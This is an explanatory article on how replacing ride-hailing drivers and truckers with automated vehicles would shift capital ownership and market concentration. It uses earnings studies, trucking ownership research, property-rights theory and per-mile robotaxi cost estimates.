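# How replacing human workers with AI shifts capital ownership and market concentration

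## What do drivers and other independent workers supply besides their labor?

Many independent workers supply capital, the equipment and buildings used to produce things, as well as labor. A ride-hailing driver brings a car, an owner-operator (a trucker who owns the truck he or she drives) brings a truck, and a freelance designer brings a computer. This is worker-owned capital, meaning equipment that a worker owns, leases or borrows to buy, and uses to earn. Most employees work with capital that someone else owns, so if a machine takes over stacking shelves from a warehouse worker, the warehouse keeps the same owner. When software replaces an independent worker who brings equipment, someone else has to provide that equipment too, so automation can change who owns the capital in a trade as well as who works in it.

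Replacing drivers with AI can also change how concentrated the trade is, meaning how far a few firms dominate it. Concentration in sales of a service can differ greatly from concentration in ownership of the equipment. HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025) reports that the ride-hailing company Uber had 55,248 drivers in Chicago in a typical month of 2024, most of whom used their own cars. Riders bought from one company, but tens of thousands of people owned the cars. A company that entered such a city with its own fleet could give riders another seller to choose from while putting thousands of cars under a single owner.

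### Where one fare goes

Uber and its American rival Lyft are platforms, which match customers with independent suppliers and keep a share of each payment. That share is called the take rate.

In 2023 Minnesota hired two economists, James Parrott and Michael Reich, to study what ride-hailing drivers earn. Uber and Lyft gave them records of more than 18 million trips from 2022. *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standard Options* (Parrott and Reich, 2024) found that the average trip in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area paid the driver $12.87 before tips and took about 25 minutes and 11 miles. The passenger was aboard for only 15 of those minutes and 8 of those miles, and the driver spent the rest waiting or heading to the pickup.

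Out of the $12.87 comes the cost of the car. Parrott and Reich put that at 63.8 cents a mile in early 2024: 28.7 cents for buying the vehicle, 10.9 for gas, 9.8 for maintenance, 7.6 for insurance, and the remainder for a phone, cleaning and licenses. Over 11 miles the total is $7.00, which leaves $5.87 for the driver's time, a little under $14 an hour. (The costs are more recent than the pay. With the tax authority's mileage rates for 2022, Parrott and Reich arrived at $14.48.)

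The estimate of the platform's cut here relies on an older example. *Financing the Gig Economy* (Buchak, 2018) described a commission of 25 percent plus a booking fee of about $1.50. On those terms, a driver's $12.87 implies a fare of $18.66, of which the platform keeps $5.79, or 31 percent. Actual cuts vary, so this is only an illustration. As a rough check, customers spent $59.8 billion through Uber in the third quarter of 2026, and the company booked $14.8 billion of that, just under a quarter, as revenue (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026). Those totals include meal delivery and freight, so they do not give a take rate for rides. Most of a platform's take is not profit. Uber's adjusted operating income was 3.9 percent of what customers spent, and the companies' expenses include liability insurance on the trips.

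HR&A Advisors, a consulting firm that Uber commissioned, estimated much lower costs for drivers. It counted only what driving for Uber adds to the cost of a car the household already has: fuel, wear from the extra miles, maintenance, additional insurance and a bigger data plan. For Chicago drivers who owned their cars, that came to 33.1 cents a mile. The table applies both methods to the same Minnesota trip.

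| Part of an $18.66 fare | Whole cost of the car (Parrott and Reich) | Extra cost only (HR&A Advisors) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, on the 2018 commission | $5.79 | $5.79 |
| The car and its maintenance | $4.22 | $2.01 |
| Fuel | $1.20 | $1.44 |
| Insurance, phone and other | $1.58 | $0.18 |
| Left for the driver's time | $5.87 | $9.24 |
| Per hour of the driver's time | $13.89 | $21.87 |

Uber paid for the lower estimate, which is a reason for caution, but most of the gap between the estimates comes from one choice that anyone can check. When Parrott and Reich leave out insurance, phone, cleaning and licenses for casual drivers, their figure falls to 49.4 cents. The remaining difference from HR&A Advisors is mainly the price of the car. Reliable data are also scarce. In *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas*, Jacobs, Reich and colleagues (2024) wrote that a lack of systematic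 records of drivers' time, pay and expenses had held back pay rules in many places. They analyzed 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers to help fill that gap.

A car owner deciding whether to drive on Saturday night should count only the extra cost of driving. An estimate of what it would cost to supply the same ride without the driver has to include the whole car, because a company that replaces the driver can't use the driver's car for free. The difference between the two totals, $3.37 on this trip, roughly measures what households contribute by having a car anyway.

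The driver's $12.87 therefore pays for both labor and equipment. Statisticians call such earnings mixed income, and how they divide it between labor and capital affects the measured labor share, the part of income that goes to labor.

### Why a platform could grow without buying cars

Uber's drivers bought, financed and fueled their own cars, and took out their own insurance alongside the platform's. At the end of 2016, six years after Uber began operating, it had nearly 800,000 drivers in the United States, by Buchak's count. At $26,154 each, the average price that Parrott and Reich found for Minnesota drivers' cars, one car per driver would have cost about $21 billion. Uber raised none of that money. A company fleet would have needed less, since many drivers work only a few hours. In Minnesota, 45 percent averaged under ten hours a week and provided just 11 percent of the trips.

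Many drivers also already had their cars. More than two thirds of households in the three cities that HR&A Advisors studied own at least one vehicle. The firm estimated from odometer readings that Uber work accounts for about 53 percent of the car's miles for a Chicago renter who drives full-time for Uber, and about 20 percent for a part-timer. Some of the other miles may be for Lyft rather than private use. In Minnesota, about a quarter of drivers worked for both companies in any given month. Even so, a part-timer's car is plainly more a household possession than a business asset.

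Uber reported paying its drivers and couriers $20.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, when it had about 8.8 million of them worldwide. That is about $2,400 each for the quarter, or around $180 a week, which again suggests that most of them work part-time. By the third quarter their number had reached 9.4 million (Uber, 2025). Couriers also supply equipment, from bicycles to cars.

Drivers have residual control over their cars, which is the right to decide how an asset is used wherever a contract does not say. Uber's rules specify a car of a certain age with four doors, but the driver decides when to take it out, whether to switch to Lyft, whether to lend it, and when to sell it. Uber's effort to move its drivers to electric cars shows the effect of lacking this right. Over 424,000 Uber drivers used an electric car in the third quarter of 2026, up 52 percent in a year, yet by the company's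 own account its 2030 goals remain out of reach (Dnistran, 2026, *A Record Number Of Uber Miles Are Happening In EVs*). Uber can offer drivers incentives to switch, while a firm that owned the fleet could order different cars.

The residual claim is the right to whatever income or resale value an asset has left after all agreed payments. Parrott and Reich's average driver pays $837 a month on the car, which pays off a $26,154 purchase in roughly three years. The driver can then keep or sell the car, which may have perhaps 100,000 miles left in it. Part of the money that goes toward buying the car on each trip is therefore saving, so the Minnesota method somewhat overstates the driver's cost. The driver also takes the loss if used-car prices fall or the engine fails in year two. Drivers who rent have no residual claim, because the resale value of their cars belongs to the rental company. In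 Chicago, they accounted for about 6 percent of the weeks of driving that HR&A Advisors sampled and paid roughly $340 a week in rent.

A platform still bears some equipment costs, because drivers can stay home. 顏 (2026) reported in Taiwan, in *搭Uber要變貴了！執行長證實將減少乘客優惠補貼司機*, that in November 2026, when Uber was short of drivers and fuel had become more expensive, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, confirmed that the company would cut rider discounts to subsidize drivers.

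### The loans behind the cars

Ride-hailing appeals most to people with low wages, who are the least likely to have a car. Greg Buchak, a finance economist now at Stanford, studied this mismatch as a doctoral student and later published the work as *Financing the Gig Economy* (Buchak 2024). The detailed estimates below come from the 2018 draft.

Uber and Lyft reached different American cities at different times between 2010 and 2016. Buchak compared zip codes that the services had entered with zip codes they had not yet entered, before and after each arrival. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of changes that happened everywhere at once. He used counts of new-car sales and car loans by zip code, registration records for individual vehicles, tax filings, and a 10 percent sample of credit files from TransUnion, a credit bureau. The method fails if the cities that got Uber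 early were already on a different trend. Those cities were larger and had better mobile broadband, but car sales in the two groups had moved together until the services arrived. When Buchak assigned the arrival dates to places at random, the effects disappeared.

In the poorer half of each metropolitan area's zip codes, new-car sales rose by about 2.6 percent after ride-hailing arrived, compared with 0.6 percent in the richer half. New car loans rose by about 2 percent in the poorer zip codes and did not change in the richer ones. Tax filings that reported under $25,000 of income rose by about 1 percent, and a full-time Uber driver at the time earned about $23,500. Buchak interprets the increase in filings as a rise in employment, which is reasonable but a little generous, since some new filers may have worked before without filing. In the poorer zip codes, annual mileage rose by over 2,000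 miles more for cars that met Uber's rules than for cars that did not, such as two-door models.

The timing reconciles Buchak's findings with drivers' use of cars they already owned. Mileage jumped as soon as the services arrived, while purchases built up over the following quarters. People who had a suitable car started driving for the services immediately, and others bought one later.

Buchak tested whether credit was holding people back by using a US rule on bankruptcy records. Credit bureaus must delete a Chapter 7 bankruptcy from a person's file within ten years, and borrowing then gets cheaper. He compared people who had gone bankrupt eight to nine years before ride-hailing arrived with people who had done so eleven to twelve years before. After it arrived, the chance of taking out a car loan in a given quarter rose by about 0.24 percentage points for those with a clean file and barely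 changed for those whose bankruptcy still showed. This is the most convincing part of the study because the groups differ in little besides the date of their bankruptcy. It covers only people with an old bankruptcy, but a cruder comparison points the same way. Loans, car sales and tax filings did not grow in zip codes where credit was tight in 2010.

Buchak also built a model of the whole market, and its results are less firm. In the 2018 draft, shutting off borrowing cut rides by 18 percent and raised prices by 25 percent. In the later version, according to SIEPR's *Car loans are a hidden driver of the ride-sharing economy*, prohibitively expensive loans cut the number of drivers by 40 percent and nearly doubled prices. The effects go in the same direction, but their size evidently depends on the model's setup. The 2018 model also compared driver-owned cars with a taxi company that buys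 cars and hires drivers. Driver ownership produced over a fifth more rides at prices about a third lower, and Buchak (2020) valued the gain at $3 billion a year. Driver ownership has this advantage because a household that wants a car anyway will accept a lower return from driving it for money. Since the taxi company in the model still pays human drivers, the comparison does not show how a driverless fleet would fare.

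Buchak told Stanford's business school that the platforms are "kind of renting your car from you in some sense." Many drivers use a lender's money to buy the car. Registration records show that after ride-hailing arrived, more cars had a lien, a lender's legal claim on the vehicle, but only among Uber-eligible cars in poorer zip codes. If the payments stop, the lender can take the car, and it is repaid before the driver gets anything. A good part of this worker-owned capital therefore belongs, in effect, to banks and finance companies. The driver keeps residual control of the car and whatever value is left after the debt is paid.

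### Automation with and without the worker's equipment

Software already automates much of ride-hailing without changing who owns the cars. The apps do the work of a taxi dispatcher, and increasingly they offer a driver the next trip before the current one ends. About 40 percent of Minnesota trips in 2022 began with no waiting. Waiting took up 12.8 percent of drivers' working time in the Twin Cities, against about 38 percent in Parrott and Reich's earlier Seattle study. Part of that drop reflects a shortage of drivers after the pandemic, and the way the companies count waiting time makes it look larger. Still, drivers gain because the same car earns money for more of each hour. The platform may take back some of that gain through its take rate, but the driver still has the car, the loan and the resale value.

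A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, replaces both the driver's time and the driver's car. Of the $12.87 that the Minnesota driver received, the only cost that goes away is the $5.87 for time. Someone else must pay for the vehicle, insurance, fuel and repairs, as well as the driving system. The driver may still owe two years of payments on their own car but can't use it to earn money from that ride. Uber (2025) described a plan to offer human drivers and autonomous vehicles in a single marketplace, so a rider could be sent either one.

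AI can likewise make a freelancer's equipment more productive or replace it. A translator who runs a translation program on her own laptop gets more out of equipment she owns. If her client buys the translation directly from an AI company instead, that company's machines do the computing, and the work no longer uses her labor or her laptop.

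## Why do some workers own their vehicles, and does automation remove the reason?

A driver whose work goes to software could, in principle, keep the car and send it out to earn money alone. How likely that is depends on why drivers own their vehicles. Trucking is a good trade for studying this because owner-operators work alongside company drivers, who drive someone else's truck. Both groups use the same roads and often work for the same carrier (the business that moves the freight).

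### One truck and two possible owners

Suppose a truck carries refrigerated food from California to Chicago. For several days the carrier can't see how the driver treats the truck. The carrier's dispatcher looks for a backhaul, a paying load for the return trip, but usually can't settle on one until the truck is close to its destination, because shippers rarely know the exact time and place much earlier. So the carrier and the driver can't write down in advance which loads the truck will take.

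*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) bases a theory of the firm on gaps in contracts. A contract gives each side some specific rights over an asset, and the owner has residual control, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. In the paper's example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the book sells unexpectedly well and the contract doesn't cover a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. If that is the printer, it will probably agree but charge the publisher extra.

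Expecting to pay that price changes what people do beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a good return load costs the carrier $60 in effort and adds $100 to the trip's profit. If the carrier owns the truck, it can send the truck for the load and keep the $100, so it makes the effort. If the driver owns the truck, the driver can refuse, and the two have to bargain. Grossman and Hart assume that they split the gain evenly. The carrier would then get $50 for $60 of effort, so it doesn't look very hard, and the truck may go home empty. Likewise, the driver has less reason to make an effort when the carrier owns the truck. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more.

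A driver's effort consists largely of taking care of the truck. A truck wears least at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to go fast and then take longer breaks. A carrier that knows only when the truck arrived can't tell which the driver did. An owner-operator bears the cost of the extra wear because the truck sells for less.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between output, which the employer can measure, and the upkeep of an asset, whose value is hard to measure. Strong rewards for output draw effort away from upkeep. An employer who owns the asset therefore does best to pay a flat wage, while a worker who owns it can safely receive strong rewards. In *The Firm as an Incentive System* (1994), they argue that performance pay, worker ownership and freedom from direct control reinforce one another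 and tend to occur together, as they do for owner-operators. Company truckers fit this pattern less well. Carriers generally pay long-distance drivers by the mile or by a share of revenue whether or not they own the truck, so company drivers have a reason to hurry while someone else pays for repairs.

Owning the truck also makes it easier for a driver to refuse a load. Truckers call this "no forced dispatch," and Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, explain why it means more for an owner-operator than for an employee. A company driver can refuse a load by quitting, but then has to find a way home without the truck. An owner-operator can drive home or to another customer. This ability to refuse causes problems for the carrier, which avoids promising tight pickup times. Drivers also spend time lining up other loads to improve their bargaining position, and both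 sides haggle.

Baker and Hubbard reduce the choice of who owns the truck to a comparison between the loss from careless driving when the carrier owns it, *C*, and the loss from bargaining when the driver owns it, *B*. Driver ownership is more efficient when *C* is greater than *B*. The comparison covers only waste, so it leaves out who gets the money. If an owner-operator gets $200 more for an unpleasant load by threatening to leave, the $200 is a transfer and does not count in *B*, but the driver may care about it more than anything in the comparison. The $200 comes from a better outside option, which is the best alternative a party has if a deal fails.

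### What on-board computers did to truck ownership

In the late 1980s carriers gained a way to reduce *C*. A trip recorder, which cost about $500, logged a truck's speed, acceleration, braking and fuel use. Systems costing $3,000 to $4,000 also sent the truck's location to the office and let dispatchers and drivers exchange short messages. Hardly any trucks had either device in 1987, and about a fifth had one by 1992. Baker and Hubbard predicted that ownership of trucks with these devices would shift from drivers to carriers, particularly on long hauls, where drivers have the most room to speed and then rest.

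Two Census surveys covered 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Owner-operators drove 14.6 percent of the trucks surveyed in 1987 and 10.1 percent of those surveyed in 1992.

| Usual distance from base | Owner-operators, 1987 | Owner-operators, 1992 | Company-driven trucks with a computer, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13–21% |
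| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% | 27–35% |

Levels of driver ownership fit the theory. Among trucks that worked beyond their local area, drivers owned a larger share of those on longer hauls. They also owned a larger share of the trucks that pulled logging, livestock, grain and dump trailers, 18.1 percent against 14 percent for other types in 1987. Those trailers rarely carry a return load, so the driver and the carrier have less to fight over. The difference between trailer types is evidence that *B* matters, because a theory based on care alone would not predict it.

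The changes over time fit the monitoring explanation less well. Owner-operators' share fell by the most percentage points on the longest hauls, where carriers installed the most computers. But the proportional drop was largest on hauls under 50 miles, where their share nearly halved even though few trucks had a computer. Something besides monitoring was also moving trucks to company drivers in those years.

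In 1992, the estimated chance that a truck was driven by a company driver was 0.96 if it had a computer and 0.85 if it did not, after adjusting for distance and for how common each trailer type was locally. This difference does not show that computers led to company ownership, because a carrier has more reason to monitor an employee than a driver who owns the truck and already pays for its wear. Baker and Hubbard therefore checked whether driver ownership fell most where computers spread fastest. The Census did not survey the same trucks twice, so they tracked groups of trucks with the same home state, product, trailer and distance, such as refrigerated vans based in California that hauled food long distances.

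Of the 3,676 groups that appeared in both surveys, 426 had both owner-operators and company drivers in both years. In those 426, a rise in computer use from zero to 20 percent of trucks was associated with an 8 percent fall in the owner-operator share, and a 15 percent fall on long hauls. A second method included all 3,676 groups by adjusting the figures for small groups toward the average for their haul distance, and it found falls of 13 percent overall and 17 percent on long hauls.

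Comparing changes can also mislead. If return loads became easier to find on some routes, carriers there might have bought both more trucks and more computers. Baker and Hubbard therefore used only the part of computer adoption that the type of cargo predicts. Carriers of petroleum and chemicals, for instance, installed more computers, partly because insurers and customers wanted trip records. For a given route and trailer, the cargo should not otherwise affect the trend in truck ownership. On this estimate, the owner-operator share would have fallen by about 15 percent without computers, instead of about 30. The method fails if customers who wanted records also began to prefer company fleets for other reasons, which is quite possible. Baker and Hubbard conclude that computers account for between a quarter and a half of the decline.

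Baker and Hubbard also used the fuel economy that owners reported in 1992 to test whether monitored drivers drove differently. Among long-haul trucks with company drivers, those with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without a computer, after adjusting for the truck's make, age, engine and load. Among owner-operators, the gain was 0.13. Better maintenance would help both groups, so Baker and Hubbard attribute the 0.16 difference between the gains to better driving. For a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year, that difference saved $620 with fuel at $1 a gallon, more than the recorder cost.

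The fuel evidence is thin, however. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and the more expensive systems show no difference. Long-haul company drivers without computers also got the same mileage as owner-operators without them, which is odd if ownership makes people drive more carefully. Baker and Hubbard reply that carriers probably put computers where driving was worst, so the unmonitored company drivers were the better ones. This explanation may be right, but the data can't confirm it.

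The ownership results also have weaknesses. Carriers chose which trucks got computers, and statistical adjustment can't fully make up for the lack of random assignment. The main estimates use the odds of having a company driver. A simpler calculation in percentage points, over all 3,676 groups, implies that putting computers in every truck would raise the company-driver share by only 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could be zero. At that rate, the actual spread of computers explains about half a point of the 4.5-point fall in the owner-operator share. Baker and Hubbard object that nearly half the groups had no owner-operators in either year, so their share could not fall. The objection is fair, but the larger estimates then depend on either 426 groups or a statistical adjustment.

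An early draft, Baker and Hubbard (2000), reported that monitoring had its strongest effect on ownership for specialized trailers, but the published paper found a weaker effect for trailers that seldom get return loads, many of which are specialized. The two versions may not sort trailers in the same way. A preliminary analysis of 1997 data found a similar relationship but a smaller overall effect, because few carriers were still adding trip recorders, the devices most strongly linked to ownership. Monitoring probably moved some trucks from drivers to carriers, but how many is much less certain.

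Computers can also spread ownership out. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make versus Buy in Trucking*, studied a different choice, whether a firm with goods to ship uses its own trucks or hires a carrier. Monitoring features pushed hauls toward the shippers' own fleets, while location and messaging features pushed them toward outside carriers, which could use the information to keep trucks full. In taxis, by contrast, Rawley and Simcoe (2012), in *Information Technology, Productivity, and Asset Ownership*, found that firms raised the proportion of cabs under fleet ownership by 12 percent when they adopted computerized dispatch. Their earlier working paper, *Information Technology, Capabilities and Asset Ownership*, proposes that the shift occurs when the technology substitutes for know-how that drivers have built up, and a driving system is an extreme case of such a technology.

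### Taking the driver out of the truck

If the California truck drives itself to Chicago and the carrier owns it, nobody aboard can race ahead and then rest, so *C* falls to zero. A trip recorder let the carrier see how a person drove, but the carrier still had to persuade that person to drive well. If the former driver still owns the truck and leases it to the carrier, the owner can still refuse a load, so *B* remains. Driver ownership requires *C* to be greater than *B*, which is no longer possible.

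*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore 1990) gives a second reason for the same conclusion. It defines ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset and illustrates this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a rich customer, but only aboard this yacht. If the yacht belongs to its skipper, who is easy to replace, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the 100, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, gets 120 and learns it.

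A former driver who keeps the truck resembles the skipper, except that the skipper still has a job. Hart and Moore prove that a person who is replaceable and makes no investment should have no control over the asset. By investment they mean effort put into skills, not money.

The driving system's developer has a stronger case for owning the vehicle. Hart and Moore also show that a party should own an asset if the asset is useless to everyone else without that party, and that two assets that work only together, such as a truck's engine and its chassis, should have the same owner. If a vehicle ran only on one developer's software, both results would favor the developer as its owner. The case is weaker for a truck that a person could also drive or that could run a rival's software. Actual robotaxi ownership may not match this prediction.

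### What care, risk and credit still decide

Someone still has to clean a driverless vehicle, change its tires and plug in its charger, and passengers can make a mess with nobody there to stop them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper shows why this need not bring back the owner-operator. Output and upkeep conflict when one worker is responsible for both, and the conflict eases when the employer can give upkeep to someone else. A driverless truck separates the two automatically, because driving no longer takes a worker's effort.

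Some upkeep is hard to check from a distance, such as whether a mechanic looked closely at a worn part, so a local owner might do better than an employee on a flat wage. In fast food, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no performance pay. Driverless vehicles could be run in a similar way, with a local business owning the vehicles in its depot and earning more if it looks after them. But this business would own dozens of vehicles rather than one, and most former drivers could not afford to start it.

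Owning a single vehicle is also risky for a worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that worker ownership works best when the worker can tolerate risk and the asset's value is fairly stable. An automated car's resale value could depend on whether its driving system is still current in five years. A company with thousands of vehicles and several lines of business can absorb a loss in value more easily than a household can.

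Credit is a larger omission from the theory. In Hart and Moore's model, the best owner ends up with the asset because the parties can pay one another to arrange it. Buchak's evidence on ride-hailing, where tight credit kept people from buying cars, shows that this can fail badly for people with low wages. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that outside financing comes with conditions. A lender may forbid the owner to sell a machine that secures the loan, and investors may insist on controlling some assets for fear that the manager will divert the returns. The more a vehicle costs, the more these limits favor owners who already have capital.

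Ride-hailing suggests that care was never the only reason for drivers to own their vehicles. An Uber driver's phone records where the car goes, much as the later truck computers did, but Uber still relies on drivers' own cars because, as Buchak argued, many households want a car anyway. Automation leaves that reason in place, since a family could use an automated car in the morning and rent it out in the afternoon. But the owner would no longer need to drive for a living. A dentist could rent out the same car, and would probably find it easier than a driver would to get a loan to buy it.

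### A car whose software belongs to someone else

The buyer of an automated car may also have less control over it than an owner-operator has over a truck. The buyer would own the vehicle but only license the driving system, and the license could let the developer decide where the car may operate, which customers it may serve and when it needs an update. In Hart and Moore's terms, the developer could exclude the owner from the only use that makes the car valuable as a business.

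Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, argues that control of physical assets lets a firm set the rules for everyone who works with them, and that people's right to leave limits abuse of this power. Owner-operators have a strong version of that right. Their leases with carriers often appear to restrict what they can do with the truck, but Baker and Hubbard report that carriers don't stop them from taking it, even when they end the lease early. A developer of self-driving software could let an owner leave with the car and still switch off its driving system.

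The buyer would then keep the residual claim, including any loss on resale, while the developer held most of the residual control. Truckers avoid that split. Baker and Hubbard point out that a carrier that controlled a truck but had no stake in its resale value would be tempted to assign it the loads that are hardest on the engine, and they find no arrangements in the industry in which owner-operators give up the right to refuse a return load.

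An automated car makes the problem easier to handle by contract, because it can log every mile, hard stop and battery charge. A lease could require the developer to pay for each, much as a rental company charges for extra miles. An investor could then safely own the car without any say over how it works, so the registration would be a poor guide to who controls it.

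## How much does it cost to replace drivers and their cars?

No matter who owns a driverless car, someone has to pay to buy it, charge it, clean it, insure it, and help it when it gets stuck. Whether that costs less than paying a driver who supplies their own car depends mostly on the driverless car's price and how many miles it drives with a paying passenger.

### The car and its sensors

Waymo, the robotaxi company that Google's parent Alphabet controls, had 4,000 cars in October 2026. Most were probably Jaguar I-PACE electric cars, to which Waymo adds cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Morgan Stanley estimates that an equipped Jaguar costs about $200,000 and its successor, the Ojai van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. Waymo had only about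 300 Ojais in service when it opened them to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets*.

The $125,000 is hard to reconcile with the price of the parts. Zeekr's base vehicle reportedly costs around $38,000, and Waymo's new driving hardware should cost less than $20,000, for a total of at most about $58,000. Import duties, sensor installation and small production runs could explain some of the difference. The $20,000 may also apply only to future cars.

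Chinese robotaxis cost much less. Baidu, the search company that runs Apollo Go, told investors in early 2026 that its current model, the RT6, costs under $30,000. The previous generation cost 480,000 yuan (about $72,000). Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of driverless cars and trucks, expects its 2027 robotaxi to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $34,000), including the driving equipment (*Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*, 2026).

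Tesla aims for the same cost range with the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. It relies on cameras, not lidar. Tesla puts the manufacturing cost under $30,000, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Another company would presumably have to pay more than that to buy one.

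### The vehicle cost of a paid mile

A robotaxi earns money only with a passenger aboard, so its price has to be spread over paid miles:

**Vehicle cost per paid mile = yearly capital charge ÷ (yearly miles × (1 − empty share))**

The capital charge is the fixed yearly payment that repays the price of the car, with interest, over its working life. For a price *P*, an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, it equals *P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ). The empty share is the share of miles the car drives without a passenger, such as on the way to a pickup or back to the depot.

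A car that costs $100,000 and lasts five years has a capital charge of about $26,400 a year if the cost of capital is 10 percent. If the car drives 60,000 miles a year and 41.1 percent of them are empty, that charge comes to $0.75 per paid mile. If 47.9 percent are empty, it comes to $0.84.

Those two shares are Waymo's in California in the second and third quarters of 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzed the company's filings with the state regulator. In the third quarter Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 18 percent more than in the second, but gave 4.08 million rides, 3 percent fewer. The average ride grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, so passenger miles rose slightly, but nearly all the additional driving was empty.

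Hubbard suggests three possible reasons, and the filings don't show which matters most. Waymo kept adding cars through a slow July and August, when it gave about 288,000 rides a week, compared with 357,000 in September. It may have been driving around new areas before opening them to riders. It was also just returning to the freeways after a pause of more than two months, and its cars may have been badly placed. All three could be temporary, but even in the better quarter, Waymo's share of empty miles was higher than on the average Minnesota ride-hailing trip, where about 27 percent of the driver's miles are empty.

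Other inputs can also come from real operations. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 69,300 miles a year and 19 rides a day per car. For the interest rate, Dina's *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a $5 billion loan to Waymo in October 2026 was priced at 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate. If the benchmark were about 4 percent, Waymo would pay a little over 9 percent. Shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders do, so 10 percent is reasonable, if perhaps low.

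The five-year life is the least certain assumption. At Waymo's pace a car would cover almost 350,000 miles in that time, and its sensors or computer could be out of date sooner. If the car lasted only three years, the yearly charge on $100,000 would rise from $26,400 to $40,200. Raising the interest rate to 15 percent instead would increase the charge only to $29,800.

The table applies Waymo's mileage, a five-year life and a 10 percent rate to each price. Tesla's and the Chinese companies' cars may drive more or less than Waymo's, so their rows show only how a cheaper car would affect an operator with Waymo's mileage.

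| Vehicle | Price | Yearly charge | Per paid mile, 41.1% empty | Per paid mile, 47.9% empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu RT6 or Tesla Cybercab | $30,000 | $7,900 | $0.19 | $0.22 |
| Pony.ai's 2027 car | $34,000 | $9,000 | $0.22 | $0.25 |
| Ojai, sum of reported parts | $58,000 | $15,300 | $0.37 | $0.42 |
| Ojai, Morgan Stanley estimate | $125,000 | $33,000 | $0.81 | $0.91 |
| Jaguar I-PACE | $200,000 | $52,800 | $1.29 | $1.46 |

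Waymo may well drive a larger share of its miles empty outside California. If its rides everywhere averaged 4.25 miles, its 400,000 weekly rides would cover only 1.7 million of its 4 million weekly miles, and more than 57 percent of the miles would be empty. Longer rides in other cities would lower that percentage, and some of the miles may be for testing. At 57 percent, an Ojai would cost about $1.11 per paid mile.

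### Charging, cleaning, remote help and insurance

Electricity is the smallest of the running costs. The Cybercab uses 165 watt-hours a mile, which *Tesla Cybercab Is Super Efficient* (Shahan, 2026) calculates would cost about 2.6 cents. If it drove 190 miles a day, as Waymo's cars do, it would need about 31 kilowatt-hours, which takes a little over an hour on the 25-kilowatt wireless charger Tesla designed for it. Five cents a mile is a fair allowance for a heavier car with more sensors.

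A robotaxi still needs a parking space to charge in and someone to clean it. A driver wipes down the seats and shuts a door that a passenger left open, but a robotaxi with an open door may have to wait for a worker, so the Cybercab's doors can close by remote command. *无方向盘的特斯拉 Cybercab，开进真实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, cites analysts' estimates that the Cybercab's cleaning and depot upkeep cost about $0.15 a mile and its insurance $0.20 to $0.35 a mile.

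Tesla's long-term target is $0.20 a mile for electricity, depreciation, insurance and repairs together. On the terms in the table, capital and electricity for a $30,000 car cost 14 cents a mile, which would leave 6 cents for insurance and repairs. Minnesota drivers pay 7.6 cents for insurance alone. The analysts' estimates of the total cost run from $0.49 to $0.90 a mile.

The best evidence that insurance could get cheaper comes from China, where Pony.ai's premium per car fell to about 40 percent of a human-driven taxi's in 2026, from about 50 percent the year before, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经審計财务业绩* (小马智行, 2026). Insurers set that price, so it is more persuasive than a company's own safety claims. In California, Waymo's collisions fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters even though its cars drove more. The regulator counts any contact,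 however minor.

Remote assistance replaces a small part of the driver's work. When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, a person gives it advice, which it can accept or reject. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, one for every 43 cars. They work 11,760 hours a week for 400,000 rides, or about 1.8 minutes a ride, compared with the 25 minutes a Minnesota driver spends on an average trip. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile.

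Empty driving adds to this cost. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, when a much smaller share of the miles was empty, so a car with nobody aboard evidently gets stuck about as often as one carrying passengers.

Rules can also keep people involved. China requires at least one remote safety operator for every three cars, according to *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”* (AutocarMax, 2026). The article cites estimates by the Chinese broker Shenwan Hongyuan that labor costs 230 yuan a day for Baidu's fifth-generation car and 77 yuan for the sixth. The second figure is about a third of the first, as one would expect if one person used to ride in each car and now watches three.

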